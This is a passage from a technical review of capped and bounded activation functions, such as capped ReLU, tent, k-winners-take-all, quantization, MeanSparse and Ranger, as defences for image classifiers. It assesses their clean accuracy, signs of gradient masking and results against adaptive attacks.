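| FGSM | 1 | 98.35% | 92.46% | 81.88% | 0.18% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 98.18% | 93.00% | 90.37% | 3.50% |
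| FGSM | 0.01 | 97.10% | 94.07% | 96.36% | 8.21% |
| PGD | none | 98.67% | 91.85% | 86.74% | 0.10% |
| PGD | 1 | 98.49% | 93.32% | 87.09% | 0.11% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 98.09% | 92.64% | 92.85% | 3.62% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 96.55% | 89.21% | 95.43% | 8.00% |

Without adversarial training, a cap of 1 changed almost nothing. Lowering the cap to 0.01 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.6 points and raised accuracy under PGD attack by 80 points. With PGD training, the same cap reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points, which more than doubled the error rate on this easy dataset, from 1.3% to 3.5%.

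At face value, a standard-trained network with a cap of 0.01 is more robust than an uncapped PGD-trained network and nearly as accurate on clean images.

### Signs of masked gradients

Several of these results match the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Three of the capped networks, but none of the uncapped ones, were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. The clearest case is the network with a cap of 0.01 and PGD training, which kept 95.43% accuracy under PGD but 89.21% under FGSM. The FGSM images are within the budget, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 89.21%. That is only 2.5 points above the uncapped network's 86.74% under PGD, and the capped network's clean accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

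The PGD attack was also weak. Its ten steps of 0.01 add up to exactly the budget of 0.1, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction, and the attack had no extra steps to correct a bad start.

The Carlini-Wagner results suggest the same problem. An attacker with no limit on how much an image can change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7, so every accuracy in that column should be close to zero. It is for the uncapped networks and for those with a cap of 1. The 8% for a cap of 0.01 means that the attack failed to find adversarial images that must exist. Sooksatra and colleagues read the rise from 0% to 8% as growing robustness and concluded that a network with the right caps would ultimately withstand the attack. The distances that the attack needed would have been more informative, as they were in Carlini and Wagner's re-test.

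Sooksatra and colleagues also ran an experiment to confirm their results, but it rests on a similar mistake. They ran PGD until the gradient became zero and measured how far it had moved from the original image. They counted a short distance as a sign of robustness, because an attacker cannot take another gradient step once the gradient is zero. However, the attacker can still use images made on another network, or a random search. A short distance means that PGD stalled early, which is a sign of gradient masking. They concluded that their earlier results were valid because this experiment agreed with them. The agreement suggests the opposite, since PGD did worst on the networks where it stalled soonest.

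The last piece of evidence is a map of the network's sensitivity to each pixel, calculated from gradients. For one picture of a 5, the total sensitivity was 26.2 without a cap, 7.4 with a cap of 1, and exactly 0 with caps of 0.1 and 0.01. Vanished gradients would give this result. In the main comparison, PGD still fooled the standard-trained network with a cap of 0.1 on most images, so a total of zero does not mean a network has no vulnerable pixels.

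Some of the 89.61% may still be real, since accuracy under standard training falls from FGSM to PGD in every row, as it should. But a real gain on MNIST might not carry over to photographs, because a neuron with a cap of 0.01 behaves much like a threshold, and Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding layer helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues' TRADES networks, which had a different architecture, were more accurate than the standard-trained network with a cap of 0.01, both on clean images and under PGD at the same budget.

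Sooksatra and colleagues state that their method is limited to small datasets such as MNIST. They write that it would need additional techniques on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the flat part of the capped function makes gradients vanish during training. They expect this problem to be worse in fully connected layers than in convolutional ones. Vanishing gradients are nonetheless useful when they block an attack.

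### Learnable caps on CIFAR-10 and the missing AutoAttack test

Two of the three researchers, Sooksatra and Rivas (2024), later tried to solve the training problem in *Dynamic-Max-Value ReLU Functions for Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Models*. Their method learns a separate cap for each neuron during training. The caps start at 100 so that gradients can pass at first, and a penalty in the loss pushes them down. The capped neurons form one extra layer just before the output. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

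Their attacks included three of the four kinds that make up AutoAttack, run separately. A ResNet-50 with learnable caps and no adversarial training had 78.9% clean accuracy, 78.2% under the strongest gradient attack and 62.9% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack is normally the weaker of the two, as it was against a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES, which had 39.9% accuracy under the same gradient attack and 50.7% under Square Attack. The reversed order, another sign of masked gradients, occurred in five of the six architectures with learnable caps on CIFAR-10 and in none of the TRADES networks.

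The true robust accuracy of the capped ResNet-50 is therefore at most about 63% at this small budget. It could be far lower, because Square Attack is usually the weaker kind of attack and nobody appears to have designed an attack for this defence. The network's clean accuracy is also low for CIFAR-10, where standard-trained ResNets reach about 95%, so the experiment cannot show that learnable caps preserve clean accuracy.

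No test of a plain capped ReLU with the full AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026. Recent comparisons of activation functions mostly omit capped ReLU. Yu and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255 in their 2026 study of curvature, but only on functions without a ceiling, and *RCR-AF* adds its ceiling to a smooth function. The closest comparison is in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), which tests eleven activations in adversarially trained ResNet-18s. They include HardTanh, which leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and is flat outside that range. ReLU gave the best clean and robust accuracy.

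## Experiments with other bounded activations

A cap limits how large a neuron's output can get. Researchers have also restricted a network's signals by pushing neurons into the flat parts of their activation functions, using activation functions that return to zero for large inputs, setting all but the strongest neurons in a layer to zero, rounding outputs to a few levels, and bounding the final class scores. These designs usually came close to the clean accuracy of a ReLU network, and most at first seemed far more robust.

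### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the observation that parts of a real neuron often behave like switches, which are either fully on or fully off and ignore small changes in their input. They kept ordinary activation functions and added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every neuron towards a flat part of its function. ReLU is flat below zero, so its penalty for an input z is max(0, z). The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 and is never exactly flat, so they penalized its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

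The table gives their results on MNIST, with FGSM at a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 97.6% / 0% | 92.3% / 81.7% | 97.0% / 94.4% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 98.1% / 0.4% | 92.3% / 91.0% | 95.2% / 94.6% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 99.35% / 5.6% | 99.32% / 83.8% | 99.33% / 98.5% |

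The saturated networks outperformed the adversarially trained ones without ever training on attacked images. They also withstood many-step attacks with no limit on the size of the change, including one that ran for 30 million steps. Their resistance to these unlimited attacks should have been taken as a sign of masked gradients.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, attributed the result to rounding. At an input of 20, the sigmoid's true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in 32-bit arithmetic its output rounds to exactly 1 and the computed slope is zero. They trained their own saturated networks and found that every element of the gradient was zero for 97.9% of the test images, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

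When they computed the gradient in a numerically stable way, FGSM reduced the sigmoid network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7% and the ReLU network's from 98.0% to 8.4%. Clean accuracy was also high in their version, at 97.2% and 98.1%, less than a percentage point below the unsaturated networks. Without the original code, they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks.

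### The tent activation

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, proposed a function that responds only to inputs near zero:

tent(z) = max(0, δ − |z|)

A tent activation with width δ = 1 outputs 0.6 for inputs of 0.4 and −0.4, and zero for any input beyond 1 or −1. An attacker can always raise a ReLU's output by pushing its input higher, whereas a tent's output eventually falls to zero. Training sets δ, and a penalty keeps the tents narrow.

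Robustness depended more on the penalty than on the tent shape. On MNIST, a network using tents with no penalty had 2.4% accuracy under PGD. With the best penalty, it had 88.4% accuracy under PGD and 99.2% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for ReLU. Clean accuracy fell much further on CIFAR-10, from 95.6% for a WideResNet-28-10 with ReLU to 85.3% with the most heavily penalized tents. This was slightly below the 86.7% of an adversarially trained ReLU network.

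Rozsa and Boult's main claim was that their tent network averaged 73.5% accuracy over six attacks on CIFAR-10, against 41.8% for adversarial training. An average over attacks is a poor measure of robustness, and two of the six had no ℓ∞ limit and should have succeeded on nearly every image. One of these, DeepFool, reduced the adversarially trained network to 9.8% accuracy but the tent network only to 83.4%. Much of the tent network's lead in the average therefore comes from DeepFool's failure against it.

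Their own tests on transferred images also suggest masked gradients. On MNIST, the best tent network had 87.6% accuracy under FGSM, but only 73.9% on FGSM images made with an ordinary ReLU network. The tent network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 73.9%, while the adversarially trained network had 91.5% accuracy under PGD.

On CIFAR-10, the most heavily penalized network, which had no adversarial training, had 84.6% accuracy under PGD and 83.6% under FGSM. The PGD figure is nine points above the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. All of Rozsa and Boult's attacks either followed the tent network's own gradients or transferred images from another network, so a random search or an attack designed for tents might greatly lower these figures.

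### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. This limits how many neurons can be active but not how strongly each one responds, so the function is not strictly a bounded activation.

The function's output jumps when one neuron replaces another among the k largest. Suppose a layer produces 5, 1.01 and 1.00, and k is 2. The next layer receives 5, 1.01 and 0. If an attacker raises the third value by 0.02, the next layer receives 5, 0 and 1.02. If the next layer's weights on the last two neurons are 3 and −3, their combined contribution changes from about +3 to about −3.

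Xiao and colleagues introduced these jumps on purpose. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, so they tried to make the examples harder to find. The jumps are so dense that gradients are a poor guide to the network's output even a short distance away. Training still works because averaging the loss over many images smooths out the jumps.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy across five attacks at ε = 0.031, and the percentages in the first column are the share of neurons that stay active.

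| Activation | Clean, standard training | Robust, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| k-winners, 20% | 91.7% | 4.2% | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| k-winners, 10% | 89.3% | 13.1% | 78.9% | 50.7% |

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports the inventors' claim that the method barely reduces clean accuracy, but in the table the most robust version lost 3.6 points after standard training and 4.6 after adversarial training.

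In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the released 10% networks at 8/255. They averaged the gradient over many slightly altered copies of each image to smooth out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the standard-trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The second figure is far below the 43.6% that Xiao and colleagues measured for ReLU with the same training, although the attacks differ. When the activation blocks the attack used in adversarial training, the network trains on nearly harmless images and learns little robustness.

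Xiao and colleagues checked for masked gradients by transferring adversarial images from other networks, including an independently trained copy. They considered this the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues replied that transfer is often weak because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside. They would have expected Xiao and colleagues to use attacks that query the network directly.

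### Quantized activations

Quantization stores each neuron's output in a few bits to save memory and computation. It also bounds the output, since only a fixed set of values is possible. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a defence in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, reasoning that rounding would remove small changes before they could grow. Their function applies tanh and then rounds to evenly spaced levels. With 2 bits, the levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. In a second version, adversarial training also adjusts the thresholds between levels.

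All the CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison were adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The ReLU network had 87.6% clean accuracy and 48.7% accuracy under 7-step PGD. The network with 2-bit activations and learned thresholds had 85.8% and 79.8%. Gaining 31 points of robust accuracy for a loss of 1.8 points of clean accuracy would be extraordinary.

Several of Rakin and colleagues' other results suggest that the quantized network's robustness to PGD isn't real. The network's accuracy was lower under FGSM (76.4%) than under PGD, and only 60.5% on adversarial images transferred from another network. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs succeeded on 82% of images with ReLU and on none with quantization. Rakin and colleagues counted this as a successful defence, but they also explained that the rounding had prevented the attack from estimating a gradient.

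In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) reimplemented the method and found severe gradient masking during adversarial training, which they attributed to tanh. Against attacks made without access to the network, their version was no more robust than a network without quantization, and sometimes less.

They also found that ordinary quantization, which uses relu6 followed by rounding, makes a standard-trained network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If values are rounded to whole numbers, for example, a change from 2.1 to 2.3 disappears because both become 2, but a change from 2.4 to 2.6 grows from 0.2 to 1. Rounding helps only while changes are small, and they tend to grow from layer to layer. With 5-bit activations, a WideResNet-28-10 kept its clean accuracy (94.7%, against 94.8% without quantization), but its accuracy under FGSM fell from 39.3% to 30.2%.

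Lin and colleagues responded by adding a penalty that keeps each layer from magnifying changes in its input. The 5-bit network then reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under FGSM. Most of the gain came from the penalty, since the same network without quantization reached 95.9% and 49.1%. Quantization raised accuracy under FGSM by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points.

However, these figures are for FGSM, a one-step attack, and accuracy under it is a poor measure of robustness in standard-trained networks. Rozsa and Boult's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 had 42.4% accuracy under FGSM but 3.0% under PGD.

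Combining several quantized networks did not help either. Tramèr and colleagues tested EMPIR, a majority vote of three networks, two of which used 2-bit activations. Its developers had reported 13.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. A simple attack on the average of the three networks' probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the smaller perturbation size of ε = 0.031.

### Bounded class scores

A classifier's last step, softmax, turns one score per class into probabilities. The usual training loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others widens, so training always pushes the scores to grow. Earlier studies had linked smaller scores to better robustness. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) asked whether applying a bounded function just before softmax would also improve robustness.

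Using γ · tanh(z) keeps every score between −γ and γ, but it does not help because z can still grow. The value of tanh(z) is 0.964 at z = 2, 0.995 at z = 3 and 0.9999 at z = 5, and each increase still lowers the loss slightly, so training keeps pushing z upwards. Kanai and colleagues proved that the loss has its minimum only at infinite z, assuming that the network can produce any value for each training image. When z is very large, a small change in the image can also change z enough to flip a score from γ to −γ. In Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, networks with large inputs to tanh had almost no accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, even though their scores were small.

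Their replacement has its maximum at a finite input:

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2z · σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

The function g(z) rises to about 1.2 at z = 2.4 and then falls back towards 1, with a mirror image for negative inputs. Pushing z beyond 2.4 therefore raises the loss. The scores are γ · g(z), so γ limits the network's confidence. With γ = 1 and ten classes, the network can give any class a probability of at most about 55%.

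The bound works here partly because it is followed by softmax, which has no trainable weights. In a hidden layer, the next layer's weights can cancel out the value of a cap. When Kanai and colleagues made γ trainable, the scores grew large again and the gain in robustness disappeared.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first for the ordinary network and then for the bounded one. Square Attack uses random search, and SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

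| Network | Training | Square Attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.3% / 31.7% | 0.3% / 23.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 54.5% / 53.8% | 56.6% / 58.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Standard | 0.2% / 30.8% | 0.1% / 13.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial | 59.7% / 60.9% | 60.6% / 62.3% |

The bounded ResNet-18 had 94.6% clean accuracy after standard training and 82.4% after adversarial training. These are close to the 95.09% of Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 and the 82.92% of Wang and Liu's adversarially trained one, although the training recipes differ.

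After standard training, the gains are large, and masked gradients alone cannot explain the resistance to random search. The figures are still upper limits on robustness, and probably too high, because Kanai and colleagues chose γ separately for each attack. After adversarial training, the bound changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.1 points, but they trained each of these networks only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

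### How often accuracy and robustness held

The table gives the change in clean accuracy relative to each paper's ReLU baseline. The last column gives the lowest accuracy from a test comparable to the original claim, whoever ran it.

| Design | Dataset and training | Clean accuracy change | Robust accuracy claimed | Lowest later or comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating sigmoid network | MNIST, standard | −0.6 | 94.4% | 1.7% (rebuilt network) |
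| Tent | MNIST, standard | −0.3 | 91.8% (average) | 73.9% |
| Tent | CIFAR-10, standard | −10.3 | 73.5% (average) | 81.2% within the ℓ∞ budget |
| k-winners, 10% | CIFAR-10, standard | −3.6 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners, 10% | CIFAR-10, adversarial | −4.6 | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| 2-bit, learned thresholds | CIFAR-10, adversarial | −1.8 | 79.8% | 60.5% |
| 5-bit with Lin and colleagues' penalty | CIFAR-10, standard | +1.0 | 51.8% (FGSM) | no many-step figure |

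Clean accuracy stayed within two points of the baseline in four of the seven rows. The two k-winners rows lost somewhat more, and only tent activations on CIFAR-10 lost as much as adversarial training usually does. Saturating networks, k-winners-take-all and EMPIR were the three designs tested with attacks built around their weaknesses, and accuracy under those attacks fell below 10% for all three.

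The saturating, k-winners and quantized designs all interfere with the gradient, through rounding errors, jumps and steps respectively. Athalye and colleagues call gradients shattered when they are missing or wrong because of how the defence computes its output. An attacker can often replace shattered gradients with a better estimate. Brendel and Bethge did this, as did Tramèr and colleagues.

None of these designs has kept both high clean accuracy and high robustness under an adaptive attack. Adversarially trained networks with bounded class scores came closest, with more than 50% accuracy under gradient-free attacks. But the same networks without the bound were about as robust, so nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training, which also lowered clean accuracy, as it usually does.

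## Caps added after training or for other purposes

Training a network with a bounded activation changes its weights as well as its activation function, so either could cause a difference in clean accuracy. Adding a cap after training isolates the cap's effect, because the weights and test images stay the same. The drop in accuracy is probably larger than in a network trained with the same cap, however, because weights can compensate for a low cap by rescaling during training.

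### Clipping to limit overconfidence

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, cap activations in trained networks to remove backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding images with a trigger, such as a small patch, to the training set under a false label. The network then gives that label to any image with the trigger. A class's maximum margin is the largest amount by which its score can exceed all other scores. In backdoored networks, the attacker's class usually has an unusually large maximum margin, which unbounded ReLUs help to produce.

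Maximum-margin activation clipping gives each channel of a convolutional layer its own cap without changing the network's weights. It starts with fairly high caps and repeatedly searches for inputs that make each class's margin as large as possible. After each search, it adjusts the caps to shrink those margins while keeping the class scores on a small set of clean images close to their original values.

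On a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 without a backdoor, clipping activations lowered clean accuracy from 91.41% to 87.47%. A variant chooses the caps so that the network labels a small set of clean images correctly, rather than to preserve its original scores. It lowered the clean accuracy of another ResNet-32 only from 93.20% to 93.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.64% to 69.41% on CIFAR-100.

The variant even raised clean accuracy when the training set was imbalanced, from 73.36% to 80.98% on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest. Most of that gain came from tuning the caps on a small balanced set of labelled images, since accuracy still reached 80.09% when the method did not use the margins. The full CIFAR-10 training set is already balanced, so there is no bias toward common classes to correct.

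Wang, Miller and Kesidis contrast their method with adversarial training, which harms clean accuracy, but they did not test the capped networks on adversarial images. Their backdoor results may hint at how the networks would do. Clipping cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.4% to 2.2%. Against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, which looks much more like an adversarial perturbation, the success rate after clipping averaged 26.2% and varied widely between networks.

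### Functions that remove small values

Two other methods for finished networks do the opposite of capping. They leave large activations alone and set small ones to zero. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2020), in *JumpReLU*, proposed replacing ReLU with

JumpReLU(z) = 0 if z ≤ κ, and z otherwise

With κ = 0.4, an input of 0.3 gives 0 and an input of 0.5 gives 0.5. They reasoned that small signals are often noise, and that blocking them also blocks part of an adversarial change. The table shows their results when the attacker has full access to the modified network. The PGD budget was 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, about a third of the usual 8/255.

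| Network | κ | Clean accuracy, ReLU | Clean accuracy, JumpReLU | PGD accuracy, ReLU | PGD accuracy, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-style, MNIST | 1.0 | 99.55% | 99.53% | 66.69% | 83.21% |
| AlexNet-style, CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 89.46% | 87.52% | 6.38% | 18.56% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 94.31% | 92.58% | 0.37% | 0.95% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.07 | 93.72% | 93.01% | 60.43% | 67.89% |

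Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and barely fell on MNIST. The standard-trained WideResNet gained almost no accuracy under PGD, even at this small perturbation budget.

Erichson and colleagues put more weight on the size of the change needed to fool a network. For the standard-trained WideResNet, DeepFool needed changes ten times as large with JumpReLU as with ReLU (14.3% of the image's size, up from 1.4%). A stronger attack needed changes only about one and a half times as large (1.9%, up from 1.3%). DeepFool treats the network as locally linear, and a function with a jump at κ violates that assumption, so most of the tenfold increase probably comes from the attack failing. Erichson and colleagues also considered comparing JumpReLU with Zantedeschi and colleagues' capped ReLU, but the capped ReLU performed poorly in preliminary tests.

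In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) pass training images through a trained network and record the largest value that reaches each layer. They then set to zero every value smaller than a fixed fraction of that maximum, usually 1/128 or 1/256. They describe this as restricting a layer's inputs to a constrained range, but it is not a cap because it sets no upper limit.

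Its effect on clean accuracy was small and often positive. When they added it to five adversarially trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points in every network, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.9 to 2.7 points. They have no explanation for the gain in clean accuracy. Doubling the threshold to 1/64 of the maximum reversed that gain in three of the five networks. In one of them, clean accuracy fell from 87.40% to 84.59%, two points below the original 86.54%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.55% to 61.08%.

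Their theoretical argument doesn't explain the robustness either, because their "empirical Lipschitz constant" compares the size of a layer's output with the size of its input, while an adversarial example depends on how much the output changes when the input changes. The function can greatly magnify a small change. If the threshold is 0.1, moving an input from 0.0999 to 0.1001 moves the output from 0 to 0.1001.

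### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* also removes small variations, but it measures them from each channel's average instead of from zero. One pass through the training set gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that enter the activation function in each channel. The operator then replaces every value within ασ of the mean with the mean itself:

output = μ if |z − μ| ≤ ασ, and z otherwise

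Suppose a channel has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.25. Inputs between 0.25 and 0.75 all become 0.5, so an attack that moves a value from 0.6 to 0.7 has no effect. An attack that moves a value from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.8, which is three times the change without the method. The method therefore helps only if attacks more often move values within that range than across its edge.

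*MeanSparse* justifies using the mean by arguing that common values carry little information. Values near the mean are the most common, so erasing the differences between them should do the classifier little harm. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, α = 0.2 changes 15.9% of them, as many as a cap one standard deviation above the mean. But the cap can remove a large part of a value, while MeanSparse changes each value by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

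The table shows results for adversarially trained networks before and after each function was in place. The attacks use RobustBench's usual budgets.

| Network | Function added | Clean before | Clean after | AutoAttack before | AutoAttack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Chen, Chen and colleagues' threshold | 75.22% | 74.97% | 42.67% | 44.00% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Chen, Chen and colleagues' threshold | 78.92% | 78.88% | 59.56% | 60.04% |
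| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | *MeanSparse* | 93.68% | 93.63% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | *MeanSparse* | 95.54% | 95.49% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | *MeanSparse* | 75.22% | 75.17% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | *MeanSparse* | 78.92% | 78.86% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

MeanSparse lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.06 points in these four networks and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Keeping the loss in clean accuracy this small requires choosing α carefully. On ImageNet, α = 0.5 lowered a ConvNeXt-L's clean accuracy from 78.02% to 76.90%, but it lowered a RaWideResNet's from 73.58% to 61.78% and also made the RaWideResNet less robust.

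The operator is flat near the mean, so it passes back no gradient there, and *MeanSparse* acknowledges that this masks gradients. Two tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with α = 0.2 suggest that masking does not explain the whole gain. Accuracy under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. Under an adaptive attack that avoids changes the operator would erase, accuracy was 53.56%, slightly below the 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD but above the original network's 51.56%.

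Under the stronger attacks behind RobustBench's ranking, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 MeanSparse networks have slightly lower robust accuracy than the unmodified ones at the ℓ∞ budget. The unmodified networks may not have faced equally strong attacks, so MeanSparse could still help a little.

MeanSparse also adds little robustness to a network without adversarial training. In a standard-trained ResNet-18, setting α = 0.35 lowered clean accuracy from 94.36% to 93.61%. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.09% to 56.36% at 1/255 but was 0.03% at 4/255.

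### Caps learned for low-precision arithmetic

Some researchers cap activations for reasons unrelated to attacks. Their results are evidence about whether a cap preserves clean accuracy, but not about whether it adds robustness. In *PACT*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2018) capped activations so that they could store each one in a few bits. Five bits allow only 32 levels, which must be far apart if they have to cover a few very large activations. A cap narrows the range, which reduces the rounding error.

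PACT trains one cap per layer together with the weights, so it shows what a network can achieve when its weights adapt to the cap. It does not isolate the cap's effect, whereas clipping a finished network does. The table gives ImageNet accuracy. DoReFa is an earlier low-precision scheme with a fixed cap.

| Network | ReLU, full precision | PACT, 5-bit activations | PACT, 5-bit activations and weights | DoReFa, 5-bit activations and weights |
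|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 55.1% | 55.2% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 71.4% |

The PACT networks' accuracy is within a point of the ReLU baseline's, and the difference includes the loss from rounding as well as from the cap. Rounding the weights too raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points, although it should not improve a network, so differences of this size may be due to chance. ResNet-50 lost 5.5 points with the fixed cap, compared with 0.2 with the learned one.

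Choi, Wang and colleagues also took a network trained on the SVHN house numbers, held its weights fixed and varied the cap of one layer at a time. In many layers, the loss settled at a low value as the cap rose. In two of the seven layers, some finite cap gave a lower loss than no cap, perhaps because the network had trained with learned caps and adapted to them.

### Caps against hardware faults

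A cosmic particle or an unstable transistor can flip a single bit while a chip is running a network. If the bit is one of the leading digits of an activation, the value becomes very large, and the error can spread through later layers and change the answer. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a tool that limits such errors by adding caps to a trained network. Ranger records the largest activation in each layer over about a fifth of the training images and clips anything above that value.

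| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy without caps | With caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.20% | 99.20% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 82.14% | 82.14% |
| VGG11 | traffic signs | 99.74% | 99.74% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 64.72% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 62.66% | 62.66% |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 52.936% | 52.940% |

The only change in accuracy is that SqueezeNet classifies two more of its 50,000 validation images correctly. The way Ranger sets the caps almost guarantees so small a change. For VGG16, the cap in each of 13 layers is the maximum value over 186,056 images. If new images resemble those, each has about a 1 in 186,000 chance of exceeding a given layer's cap, so 50,000 images should produce about 3.5 such cases across all 13 layers. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman found five. When they set the excessive values to zero instead of clipping them to the cap, the network misclassified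 three of the five inputs. Even in these rare cases, correct classification depended on the value being large, but not on its exact size.

Caps at lower percentiles of the observed activations were tested on a network that predicts a car's steering angle. Typical error here means the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Cap set at | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
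|---|---|---|
| Observed maximum | 2.65 | 6.07 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.88 | 8.57 |
| 99th percentile | 4.08 | 12.37 |
| 98th percentile | 4.88 | 13.94 |

Clipping only one value in a thousand raised the average error by 9% and the root-mean-square error by 41%, so most of the added error was in a few frames. The single-neuron calculations suggested a smaller effect, since a cap at about the same percentile barely changed the output. But a layer with 10,000 activations has, on average, ten values per image above its 99.9th percentile, and Horváth and Al-afandi's mask detector shows that a rare large value can be the informative one. Clipping would probably harm a classifier less than a steering model, because a small shift in a classifier's scores changes the label only when two classes are nearly tied.

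The accuracy lost by capping a finished network therefore depends mainly on how far the cap is below the observed maximum activation. In six classifiers, a cap at the maximum caused no measurable loss, and the loss grows as the cap moves into the range that the network normally uses. The percentile at which the cap is set doesn't fully determine the loss, because the values above the cap may matter more in one network than in another. The losses from Wang, Miller and Kesidis's two ways of choosing caps differed by 3.8 points on the same architecture and dataset.

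Other fault-protection work sets tighter limits or replaces the activation function. *FitAct* (2021) learns a separate cap for each neuron, whereas Ranger uses one per layer. It learns these caps in a short phase after ordinary training. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compares ReLU with two bounded functions, sigmoid and its piecewise linear version, in networks that divide an image into labelled regions. The bounded functions made the networks more resistant to bit flips, but the ReLU network labelled regions most accurately on the embedded device.

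### A low cap for spotting unfamiliar inputs

*ReAct* (2021) uses a much lower cap to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It clips the activations of the last hidden layer, typically at a level that 90% of activations on familiar images stay below. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), neurons in that layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 have nearly the same average activation on familiar images, but unfamiliar images produce sharp positive peaks in some neurons. Those peaks can make the network overconfident. Clipping them lowers its score for unfamiliar images more than for familiar ones, so a threshold on the score separates the two groups better.

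ReAct is weak evidence that a low cap preserves clean accuracy, because the method can work even if the cap lowers accuracy. The cap comes after all the hidden layers, so a system can compute the label from the original activations and use the clipped ones only to judge whether the input is familiar. This takes one extra multiplication by the last layer's weights.

### Random faults and chosen perturbations

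On average, a random bit flip changed the answer of the six classifiers in 14.92% of trials without caps and in 0.44% with Ranger's caps. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman assume that the input image is intact and exclude adversarial attacks, so these results do not show whether caps resist such attacks.

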